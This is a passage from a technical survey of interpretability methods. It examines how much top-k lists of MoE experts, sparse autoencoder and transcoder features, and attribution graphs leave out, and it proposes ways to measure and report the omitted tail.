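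*The Expert Strikes Back* also tested whether labelled experts contribute to the words their labels imply. For an expert that completes idioms, a test sentence might be "We need to address the elephant in the room", with "room" as the target. In most cases, the expert was the largest contributor to the target in its layer or among the top eight. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so a place in the top eight means little more than that the router selected the expert. The expert was absent from 80% of prompts written for other experts, which is good evidence that the labels track routing. The test measured contributions without removing any experts, so it doesn't show that the target word depended on the expert. The paper recommends checking labels by ablation.

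### Changing the weights of chosen experts

*What Gets Activated* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists experts separately by preference and by influence. Domain experts are those the router chooses often and confidently for one kind of text, and driver experts are those whose router scores, when changed, alter the model's predictions most. On a test of recognising emotions in dialogue, lowering the scores of domain experts reduced DeepSeekMoE's accuracy from 60.8% to 55.6%, and lowering those of driver experts reduced it to 51.5%. In Mixtral, accuracy fell from 51.4% to 43.1% for domain experts and to 44.1% for driver experts, so the experts chosen for influence did not consistently have the larger effect. By Yoon and colleagues' formula, the response to a small change in score is proportional to the expert's weight, so ranking experts by the effect of changing their scores partly ranks them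 by weight again.

Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) separate expert identity from weight more cleanly in *What MoE Routing Controls*. In each of 16 middle layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, they identified the expert that the router most often ranked first for Chinese words about religion. Then they raised those experts' router scores while the model continued neutral English phrases such as "Let me tell you about". This made English words about religion about seven times as probable as raising random experts' scores did. Since the experts were identified using Chinese words, they can't simply have been repeating those tokens.

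Promoting an expert this strongly gives it a weight of about 0.96, whereas the top expert normally has about 0.42, so Athmaram and colleagues repeated the test with a range of weights. At a weight of 0.42, the religion experts still raised the probability to 3.45 times its normal value, though the result on a second list of religious words was too uncertain to confirm this. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. Random experts had no such effect at any weight. Athmaram and colleagues conclude that the direction of the effect depends on which expert is promoted, and the size on its weight.

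This supports naming experts, but only as part of a path through many layers. Promoting just the few experts that Chinese and English religious words share had a much weaker effect, and even promoting the full path raised the probability of religious words to only 0.8%. When Athmaram and colleagues promoted experts associated with money, the model's next-token probabilities shifted, but the text it wrote contained no more words about money than before. Promoting experts associated with the format of clock times did change the text. After a colon that would normally introduce a data type in code, the model wrote strings of digits, probably because each digit made another digit more likely.

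### Later layers choose different experts

Removing one expert changes the input to every later router. Suppose the router in layer 20 selects eight experts, and the eighth-ranked expert has a score of 1.02 and the ninth has 1.00. If removing an expert in layer 10 lowers the eighth expert's score to 0.99 and leaves the ninth's unchanged, the ninth replaces the eighth, and layer 20 adds a different vector to the residual stream. The routing record from the original run then no longer describes the run in which the experimenter measured the effect.

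Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, studied these switches in Qwen3.6 and Gemma4. They replaced one active expert at each of up to three layers and measured how much the difference between two answers' logits changed. Then they repeated the replacements while forcing the other layers to keep their original experts, though the weights on those experts could still change. The average size of the effect fell to 91% of its original value in Qwen3.6 and 93% in Gemma4, so most of the effect doesn't depend on later switches.

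Gradient-based methods for predicting the effect of removing an expert can't capture a sudden switch between later experts. When later experts could change, a method that also used second derivatives had an average error of 0.055 logits in Qwen3.6 and 0.122 in Gemma4. Fixing the later experts reduced the errors to 0.0002 and 0.0014. Quadrupling the number of points at which the method sampled the derivatives hardly helped. A top-k list of influential experts from such a method can therefore miss experts that matter because removing them changes which later experts are used.

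Xu and colleagues' own method estimates those switches from the scores and outputs of experts that the router nearly selected. They tested it on 32 combinations of two or three replacements for each of 24 questions. In Qwen3.6, it found 79% of the five most influential combinations, compared with 63% for the gradient-based method. Adding up the measured effects of the single replacements found 69%, although each measurement already included the switches that the replacement caused on its own. Their method isn't yet a practical shortcut because it takes more computation than making the replacements and running the model.

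## Sparse feature models and the error they leave

A short list of features leaves out more than a short list of heads, neurons or experts does. Features come from a second model that never reproduces the network perfectly, so the list omits that model's error as well as the unlisted features.

Researchers accept this error because neurons are often hard to label. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the usual explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions must then overlap, and one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts.

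A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the separate directions. Its encoder takes an activation x, the vector at one layer and token position, and computes a score for every feature in its dictionary. A selection rule σ keeps a few of these scores as coefficients and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then multiplies each selected feature's direction by its coefficient and adds up the results. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write this as

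$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \text{error} = x - \hat{x}$$

where the matrices W and offsets b come from training. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest scores. The other common rule, JumpReLU, keeps every score above a threshold learned separately for each feature, so the number of active features varies between tokens.

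In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) studied public TopK autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a small language model. These autoencoders keep 16 of 32,768 features at each position and leave 12.5% of the activations' variance unexplained in layer 3 and 14.8% in layer 4.

### What the error term contains

Some of the error comes from features that are in the dictionary but didn't pass the selection rule, and some from features that the dictionary never learned. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites the example of Claude 3 Sonnet, which can list all the London boroughs, although a dictionary of 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. Coefficients can also be too small. Engels and colleagues found that reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations in Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders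 for Google's Gemma 2 models. Finally, part of an activation may not be a sparse sum of directions.

To separate these causes, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map that predicts the error vector from the activation. The part it predicts is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error. Later work has adopted this split. If a dictionary consistently misses some direction, that direction appears in the error whenever it appears in the activation, so a linear map can find it.

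Across autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance. The error's squared length was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained. Larger dictionaries had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, when the number of active features stayed the same. In some other layers it shrank a little. If the middle-layer trend continues, a larger dictionary will never remove the error there. A better search for the coefficients cut the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part.

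It's less clear that the two parts differ in kind. When Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part, it left 59% of the nonlinear error and 54% of the linear error unexplained, a difference of only five percentage points. Both parts affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so neither is harmless noise.

O'Neill and colleagues tried to reduce the linear error by training autoencoders only on medical text. These explained 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope autoencoders of similar size, and a linear map could predict less of the remaining error. But the nonlinear error was a larger share of the activation's variance than with Gemma Scope, so it seems to have grown even though the total error shrank. About 94% of the training examples came from one collection of medical entrance exam questions, so the improvement may not extend to other medical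 writing.

People often call all of this "dark matter", but they don't always mean the same quantity, so two papers can report different amounts without contradicting each other. Engels and colleagues use the term for all the unexplained variance in activations. O'Neill and colleagues often mean the linearly predictable part, which they treat as features still to be learned. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, mean the parts of a model's mechanisms that their method doesn't reveal. They measure error in reproducing the outputs of feed-forward blocks, so a 12% error there isn't comparable with a 12% error on the residual stream, which also carries the outputs of earlier layers.

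### From a transcoder to an attribution graph

An autoencoder describes an activation but not the computation that produced it. A transcoder reads the input to a feed-forward block and learns to reproduce the block's output through sparse features, so it can take the block's place. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can write to the block outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstructed output at layer ℓ is

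$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read from layer ℓ′.

Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the research model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and its reconstruction error is about 11.5%. For Haiku, the figures are 30 million features, 235 active per token and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

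When the 10-million-feature transcoder replaced all the feed-forward blocks, the resulting model's most probable next token matched the original model's on only 50% of test prompts. The test prompts were ones that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the match would probably be better on ordinary text. Even so, this is a large loss for a transcoder that reproduces nearly nine-tenths of its training target.

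To explain a single prompt, they build a *local replacement model*. They run the original model, record its attention patterns and the denominators of its rescaling steps, and hold these fixed. At every layer and position, they also add back the transcoder's error, $y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$, as a constant. The result matches the original model's output exactly, but only because the error terms supply whatever the transcoder misses, so even a transcoder with no features would match.

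With attention and rescaling fixed, features affect one another linearly. The effect of feature s on a later feature t is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of s and $w_{s \to t}$ is constant for that prompt. An attribution graph shows these effects as edges between nodes, which are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the output logits. An earlier method, sparse feature circuits, already used error nodes, which O'Neill and colleagues consider only a partial remedy.

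Error nodes have no inputs, so a trace that reaches one stops there. In one case, Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing code in a prompt with scrambled spelling, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show where the refusal came from.

### Scoring and pruning a graph

The error nodes make every graph add up, so it is useful to measure how much of the graph runs through them. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores for this, which a small invented graph can illustrate. In this graph, one token feeds features A and B, which feed a logit. Error 1 feeds the features, and error 2 feeds the logit directly.

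| Receiving node | Token | Feature A | Feature B | Error 1 | Error 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 4 | | | 1 | |
| Feature B | 1 | | | 1 | |
| Logit | | 3 | −1 | | 1 |

The calculation drops the signs and divides each row by its total. The logit then gets 0.6 of its input from A, 0.2 from B and 0.2 from error 2. Feature A gets 0.8 of its input from the token, and B gets 0.5.

The **replacement score** is the share of influence on the logit that comes from the tokens through features alone. Here it is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58. The other 0.42 starts at an error node.

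The **completeness score** considers only each node's direct inputs. It is the average share of input that doesn't come from error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the logit. The shares are 0.8 for the logit, 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B. With weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.2, the average is 0.77.

In a larger graph, influence can travel along paths of any length. If $\hat{A}$ is the table of shares, the total influence along all paths is

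$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

Because both scores ignore signs, they would stay the same if error 2 contributed −1 instead of +1, even though the logit's total would fall from 3 to 1. Adding two features that contribute +10 and −10, both driven entirely by the token, would raise the replacement score to 0.92 without changing the logit. The scores therefore share the weakness of counts based on absolute contributions, where cancelling terms inflate the total.

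Path length matters too. If 80% of every node's input comes from non-error nodes, a path of two steps keeps 64% of its influence free of error, and a path of four steps keeps 41%. Ameisen and colleagues give typical figures for cross-layer transcoders and for ordinary ones trained separately on each layer:

| Transcoder | Average path length | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 2.3 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
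| Per-layer | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Raising each completeness score to the power of the path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores. This rough calculation suggests that cross-layer transcoders score higher mainly because their paths are shorter. Shorter paths make a graph easier to read, but they can also misrepresent the model. On a prompt asking for Copenhagen's country, the per-layer graph has a chain of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers, which the cross-layer graph collapses into features in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the model might build up the signal layer by layer. If it does, the cross-layer graph misrepresents how it does so.

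Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is to prune the graph. The algorithm ranks nodes by their influence on the logits and keeps the top ones, up to 80% of the total influence. It then prunes the edges similarly, with a threshold of 98%. In the invented graph, the influences are 0.60 for A, 0.58 for the token, 0.22 for error 1, and 0.20 each for B and error 2. The top three have 78% of the total, so the algorithm keeps only those. This removes B, the only feature that counted against the answer. If pruned nodes count as errors, the replacement score falls from 0.58 to 0.48.

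For one real prompt, in which the model had to complete an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues show what different thresholds do:

| Threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

They call their choice of thresholds arbitrary. As with circuit faithfulness curves, the size of the explanation depends on the threshold the researcher chooses, and a reader who sees only the 27-node graph can't tell how much a 236-node graph would have added.

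### Current scores and what they leave out

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent scores. A standard TopK transcoder keeps the same number of features in every layer, although some layers are much harder to reproduce. Keeping ten features in each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base left over 40% of the variance unexplained in layers 15 to 19 and under 4% in the last layer. Zhuo and colleagues instead pool the features of all layers and keep the 360 with the highest scores for each token. Layer 16 then gets about 14 features on average, and the last layer about one.

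| Method | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Same k in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Pooled over a batch of tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |

A replacement score of 0.617 means that 38% of the influence on the answer still starts at error nodes. Doubling the number of active features lowered the unexplained variance by only about 9%, and doubling the size of the dictionary lowered it by only about 11%. If those trends continued far beyond the tested range, halving the unexplained variance would take about 200 times as many active features or a dictionary about 76 times as large.

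The scores are averages over 100 prompts. Zhuo and colleagues kept only prompts that the model answered correctly with an uncommon word that hadn't appeared earlier in the text. This excludes easy cases, but also every mistake the model makes.

A high score also doesn't measure how well a graph explains attention, because the graph takes the attention patterns as given. Even a graph with a perfect score could therefore leave out the interesting part of the computation. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this answer back to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt". In another example, a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in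 the list of options, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

A graph of active features also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity helps explain the output. For example, Haiku has features for declining to answer, which known names suppress. When it makes up an answer about an unfamiliar person, it does so partly because those features are off.

Finally, the scores measure influence in the replacement model, which may respond differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues changed the same activations in both models. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the squared difference was about 40% of the size of the change, and the mismatch grew quickly over further layers. The graphs were better at predicting which features matter to each other. The influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with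 the effect of removing the first. I think a graph is a decent source of hypotheses about nearby features but simulates the whole model poorly.

### Why a small error can change the answer

Training a sparse model minimises the squared length of its error, which gives every direction equal importance, although the network's later layers do not. Suppose an activation has a variance of 99 along direction u and 1 along direction v, and the answer depends only on v. A dictionary with a single feature for u explains 99% of the variance but captures nothing that determines the answer. Friedman and colleagues' simplified attention heads failed on new inputs for a similar reason, since the discarded directions had varied little in training.

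Percentages of variance also make errors look small. If 11.5% of the squared length is missing, the error vector is about a third as long as the original vector. At 27%, it is about half as long. When transcoders replace every block, each later layer receives inputs that earlier errors have distorted.

The errors also differ from random noise. Engels and colleagues describe an earlier study in which replacing activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions hurt predictions more than adding random errors of the same length did. Two follow-ups found that this gap disappears if the random error points along the difference between two real activations. So the errors probably do more damage than noise because they lie in directions that the model uses. O'Neill and colleagues cite a test in which inserting a 16-million-feature autoencoder into GPT-4 made its predictions only as good as those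 of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

The comparison of transcoders by Zhuo and colleagues contains a milder example. JumpReLU left the most variance unexplained but had the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this score to JumpReLU's larger number of active features, which gives influence more routes through the graph.

### Features at the cutoff

A TopK rule can turn a tiny change in the activation into a large change in the features it lists. Suppose an autoencoder with k = 1 has two features at right angles, with scores of 1.00 and 0.99. It lists the first feature and leaves the second in the error term. If the second score rises to 1.01, the autoencoder lists that feature instead. The activation moves by only 0.02, but the decoded features move by 1.42, about 71 times as far. The error term moves almost as far in the opposite direction, so the two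 changes nearly cancel.

Li tested five public pairs of TopK autoencoders, each pair covering two successive layers of a small Pythia model. Setting one active feature to zero in the earlier layer changed which features the later autoencoder selected in 74% to 89% of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in coefficients.

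An attribution graph normally keeps the original selection, so it misses all of these switches. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every feature's score and then selects the top k again:

$$\text{standard graph: } z + m \odot d \qquad\qquad \text{margin graph: } \text{TopK}(p + d)$$

The vector z holds the original coefficients, p holds the scores before selection, and d holds the predicted change in those scores. The mask m multiplies each feature's change by 1 if the feature was already selected and by 0 otherwise. On the main Pythia-70M pair, the median error of the predicted coefficients fell from 74% of the true change to 12%. With an autoencoder that keeps every positive score, the standard graph's error was 7.5%, so most of the error comes from forcing the list to have exactly k entries.

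The margin graph predicted the list better than the standard graph did, but it predicted the model's behavior worse. Li wrote each graph's predicted coefficients back into the model, kept the error term at its original value, and measured the model's preference for the verb form that agrees with its subject. The standard graph's predictions of the change in that preference were off by 0.146 nats on average. The margin graph's were off by 0.285, which is worse than the 0.237 error from predicting no change at all. Decoding the features that enter and leave the list gives too large a change in the activation. The real error term changes to cancel the excess, so holding it constant leaves the excess in.

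This is a problem for attribution graphs in general, because they treat error nodes as constants. If a researcher switches off a feature and two others drop off the list, the model may have changed very little, and most of the difference may have moved into the error term. Li also tried to predict changes two layers ahead. With the standard graph, decoding the features at the middle layer and ignoring the change in its error term gave a relative error of 88%. Following the change through the residual stream gave 5%. The models were small and the output test covered one task, but the arithmetic behind the effect applies to any TopK dictionary.

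Features near the cutoff also make lists from different training runs look more different than they are. Li trained autoencoders from different random starting points and rewrote each one's features as combinations of another's. These combinations reproduced 85% of a graph when they could use all of the other autoencoder's features, but only 47% when limited to its selected features. Restoring the tenth of the unselected features nearest the cutoff recovered 73% of that loss, compared with 11% for a random tenth.

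Some features below the cutoff matter because of what they do in combination. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, tested short lists of transcoder features on the task of working out who received the drink. They ranked features with a gradient-based estimate of their effect, then checked features just below the cutoff for joint effects with features on the list:

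$$\text{Syn}(b, c) = M(\{b, c\}) - M(\{b\}) - M(\{c\})$$

where M is how much of the behaviour a set of features restores. The value is positive for AND partners. Promoting features with high values raised faithfulness in Llama-3.2-1B from 27% to 30% with 50 features per prompt. With 200 features, it was 43% either way. Joint effects therefore explain a little of what a 50-feature list misses, but most of the behaviour is still missing with four times as many features. Listing the most active features, which is what many feature viewers display, worked much worse than the gradient-based ranking at every length they report in detail.

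### The features that reach the write-up

After pruning, a graph may still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers shorten it again by hand. Ameisen and colleagues group features with similar roles and draw a diagram of the groups they find most interesting. The published diagram is the shortest summary in the process and the only one without a score. The researchers deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour it explains, because it leaves out parts that are "boring" but necessary, such as features that recognise a prompt as a maths problem.

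Researchers have tested the diagrams by intervention, with some impressive results. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made the model confidently answer 98 instead of 95, as if it were adding 9 to 9 in the last place. Suppressing those for a number ending in 9 gave 91, though by the same reasoning the model should have added 6 to 6 and answered 92.

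These tests are fairly lenient. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features, set them to the negative of their normal values instead of zero, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is almost certain to appear, so a match is informative mainly for effects further along the chain. The tests can confirm that the named features matter, but they can't rule out a role for the unnamed ones.

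Each named feature also needs a label, which researchers usually write after reading the texts on which the feature is most active. Addition is one of the few tasks where they can check a label against every possible input, such as all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Ameisen and colleagues did this and found numerous mistakes in their own labels. For example, they had labeled one feature as detecting sums that end in 5, but it detects additions of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. They expect labels to be worse for vaguer subjects such as refusals, where no such check exists.

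A label can also be too broad. Across twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", many features looked like "say 'during'" features, but no single feature was active on all twelve. Lasy and colleagues' descriptions of expert routing combine labelled features, so they would repeat mistakes of this kind.

A feature can be easy to label and still play no part in what the network does. Shi and colleagues point to autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values, yet which scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

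### Are the features worth the error?

Sparse features leave out so much that plain neurons might do as well. Neurons leave no error term, although a list of the top neurons still omits the others. Ameisen and colleagues found neurons clearly worse than transcoder features on both reconstruction and interpretability. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) revisited the comparison in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, keeping only the most active neurons in each layer and treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate features.

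On Gemma 3 4B, this worked badly at first, leaving more variance unexplained than a constant guess would. After a single linear map was trained to correct each layer's output, the neurons matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, but still left much more variance unexplained. Further corrections reduced the unexplained variance without improving the predictions, which is direct evidence that variance is a poor measure of what matters. The comparison favours the neurons in one respect, because the linear map was trained partly on the model's predictions, whereas a standard transcoder is trained only to reconstruct the layer's output.

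They then examined 13 public transcoders and found that many features were close copies of single neurons, both in what activates them and in what they output. In late layers, these *neuron features* often made up half or more of all feature activations. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the contributions of the neuron features involved in addition cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

The features that don't copy neurons have weaker support. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how a transcoder and the block it replaces respond to small changes in their input. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 both for all features and for the neuron copies alone, but about 0.05 for the rest. The rest were also less likely to reappear when training started from a different random point. In a dictionary of a million features, only 22,000 had a close match in a second run. Nearly half of those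 were copies of the layer's neurons, which number 20,480 if each sign is counted separately.

Transcoders still do some things better than neurons. For 76% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself, while almost no neurons were. At practical list lengths, attribution graphs built from Gemma Scope transcoders also had higher replacement scores than those built from neurons. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when judged only by their strongest examples, but noticeably harder when judged by examples from their whole activation range, so a label based on a neuron's top few texts will miss its other meanings.

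The choice therefore depends on what the list is for. A transcoder can provide features for concepts that no neuron represents separately, which is worth some error, particularly in early layers, where neuron features are rare. The evidence favours neurons for predicting what a late layer does to the output. This evidence comes mostly from dense models with up to 27 billion parameters and from transcoders that cover one layer at a time. Shabalin and Piotrowski's early results on cross-layer transcoders suggest the same, since the features that rely most on writing to later layers resemble the model's neurons least.

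## Measuring and reporting what truncation loses

The same few experiments can test a top-k list of heads, neurons, experts or features. A researcher must first specify the behaviour, the unit, the ranking quantity and the total, because changing any of these can reverse the result.

The behaviour is a score, such as the margin between two answers, averaged over a stated set of prompts. Fixing the unit also means fixing the pool of components under study, since the tail is everything in the pool that the list omits. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) avoids scoring faithfulness because a circuit's complement is hard to define, especially for a single component. Stating the pool removes most of that difficulty. Niels and Iván point out that a list with unnecessary parts can start to pass the minimality test once someone divides the network more finely, and stating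 the pool prevents this too.

Components can be ranked by weight, contribution or effect, using either signed or absolute values. The sign of an estimated effect can depend on the sample of prompts. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) estimated the effects of connections on ten resamples of the same training prompts. On the task of working out who received the drink, 9.1% of GPT-2 small's connections had a positive estimated effect on some resamples and a negative one on others. The total is the denominator of a coverage figure such as n90.

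### The procedure

1. Rank the components on one set of prompts and keep another set for testing. Repeat the ranking a few times. Makou and colleagues suggest retaining only the connections that most runs select.
2. Choose list lengths that roughly double, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, up to the whole pool.
3. At each length, keep only the listed components and measure the behaviour. This removes the tail as a group.
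4. At each length, switch off only the listed components and measure the behaviour again.
5. Do the same with random sets that have as many components from each layer as the list does.
6. Repeat the tests with a different reference value, and on prompts that differ in ways that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right.

Measuring the combined effect of the tail components requires removing them together, rather than adding up the effects of removing each one alone. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that each individual effect includes interaction terms, which depend on the state of the other components. In GPT-2's name task, these terms hide some components and inflate the measured effects of others.

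If the tail matters, removing it in sections can show where. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* did this one band of layers at a time. Removing the unlisted heads in either of two late bands raised the margin by 0.35 to 0.99 nats, depending on the band and the type of label. Removal lowered the margin only in the band the paper calls the encoder, by 0.07 to 0.17 nats. A single figure for the whole tail would have hidden these opposite effects.

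The procedure is practical for most models that researchers can run. Ten list lengths, two tests, two reference values and 100 prompts take 4,000 runs of the model. Thirty random sets at every length would add 120,000, so it makes sense to run those only at the lengths that matter for the claim.

### The listed share and the tail share

Let L be the list, U the whole pool, and m(X) the average score when the researcher keeps only the components in X. The listed share S and the tail share T are

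$$S = \frac{m(L) - m(\varnothing)}{m(U) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad T = \frac{m(U \setminus L) - m(\varnothing)}{m(U) - m(\varnothing)}$$

S and T both equal 1 for the full network and 0 for the empty set. Suppose the full margin is 2.0 nats, the margin with nothing kept is 0, the top two components alone give 1.5, and the tail alone gives 1.1. Then S = 1.5/2.0 = 0.75 and T = 1.1/2.0 = 0.55.

The two components therefore preserve 75% of the behaviour when kept alone, but removing them reduces it by only 45%. Someone who ran just the keep-only test would probably conclude that the tail contributes 25%, although the tail alone preserves 55%. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) reports the same information as faithfulness, which is S, and a removal score called *kill*, which is 1 − T.

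Here S and T add up to 1.30. A sum above 1 indicates overlap, where each set can do some of the same work without the other. A sum below 1 indicates dependence, because part of the behaviour needs components from both sets. The 20 top-ranked connections that Punzo and colleagues removed from GPT-2 small show dependence. T was 0.014, and S must have been below 0.85, because reaching 0.85 took 1,342 connections. The sum is therefore less than 0.87, and probably much less.

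The final rescaling can also push the sum above 1, because it enlarges what remains after a component is removed. Freezing the scaling factor at its full-model value separates this effect from overlap between the components.

If every component simply added its own fixed amount, S and T would add up to exactly 1. But a sum of 1 doesn't prove that the components are additive. A toy circuit from Chen and colleagues shows why. One unit needs both A1 and A2, another needs either A3 or A4, and the output is the sum of the two units. If each unit supplies half the output, different lists give these results:

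| Listed components | S | T | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A1, A2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| A1, A3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| A1, A2, A3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| A1, A3, A4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Listing A1 and A2 splits the circuit into two independent halves. Listing A1 and A3 separates the partners in both units, and the sum is 1 only because the loss from separating the AND partners equals the gain from separating the OR partners. A sweep over k can reveal this cancellation. If the ranking is A1, A3, A2, A4, the sum goes from 0.5 to 1.0 to 1.5 as k rises from 1 to 3, which could not happen in an additive circuit.

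When the sum is above 1, another test can show which of the overlapping components produced the output on a normal run. The researcher switches off a group of components and holds some later ones at their normal values so that they can't compensate. In GPT-2's name task, ordinary removal gave the Name Movers an effect of 0.14 and their backups 0.74. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues averaged over different choices of which later components to hold, and got 1.16 for the Name Movers and 0.60 for the backups. This measure ranks the heads that normally perform the task above their backups.

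Either share can also fall outside 0 to 1. If the tail normally suppresses the answer, S can exceed 1 and T can be negative. Clipping such values to 0 or 1 would hide this suppression.

The score of the empty set should be measured, because it is often not zero. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, the listed heads preserved 49% of the margin for symbol labels and 59% for rare words. With no heads kept, the margins were −0.14 and 0.19 nats. Using those as the zero points gives S = 0.59 for symbols and 0.51 for rare words, so symbols now score higher. Random sets from the same layers score 0.06 and −0.03 on this scale, so the list did far better than chance on both.

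### Summarising the sweep in one number

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025 to compare methods for finding circuits, reduces the curve of S against circuit size to two scores. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so a perfect match scores 0. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), CPR is suited to finding the parts that help a model do a task, while CMD is suited to explaining everything the model does, including unwanted behaviour.

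A high CPR is therefore poor evidence that a list describes the model accurately. For the name task in Gemma-2 2B, the baseline method in Nikankin and colleagues' comparison had a CPR of 5.6, so its circuits averaged more than five times the full model's score. The ranking used for CPR is by signed value, so connections that oppose the answer come last. Raising CPR can also worsen CMD. When they kept only connections with a consistent sign, GPT-2's CPR on the validation prompts rose from 2.93 to 3.19, but its CMD worsened from 0.041 to 0.097.

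Both areas give the step from 1% to 2% of the model the same importance as the step from 50% to 51%, where nearly every list already works. Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose a score that averages over list lengths on a logarithmic scale and gives no credit for exceeding the full model. They compared two curves for subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. One recovered the behaviour from the smallest circuits onward, and the other stayed at zero until about 1% of the pool and then overshot:

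| Score (higher is better) | Early curve | Late curve |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The logarithmic score is the most relevant of the three for judging a top-k summary, because readers see only the part of the curve where k is small. But it does not penalize overshoot, so a list that omits strong suppressors can still receive a perfect score. Publishing the curves of S and T avoids having to choose among the scores.

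None of these areas shows whether the listed components are specific to the task, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues also subtract the average damage that removing a list does to other tasks. On Qwen3-1.7B, lists from signed EAP-IG scores were as good as any at disabling four of the five tasks. But for three of the five tasks, removing the list damaged the other tasks more, on average, than the intended one.

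### Checking for components that the ranking missed

A fast ranking can put an important component near the bottom. Kramár and colleagues check for this without testing every component. They replace all the components in a random subset at once, repeat this for other subsets, and compare the average effect of the subsets that include a given component with that of the subsets that don't. The difference estimates the component's own effect. A statistical test on these differences gives a bound, such as 99% confidence that no component outside the top 1,024 has an effect larger than θ.

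The bound applies only to the largest single omission, so it doesn't limit the combined effect of the tail. A million components with effects of 0.001 nats each would all fall under a bound of 0.002 nats, but their effects could add up to 1,000 nats. Only a test that removes them together can rule this out.

The method also assumes that effects roughly add up. Suppose two components back each other up, so that removing both raises the loss by 2 nats and removing either one alone has no effect. If each component is in the removed subset with probability 0.1, its partner is missing only a tenth of the time, so the method estimates each component's effect at 0.2 nats. This is better than the zero that single removals would give, but it's still a tenth of the pair's combined effect.

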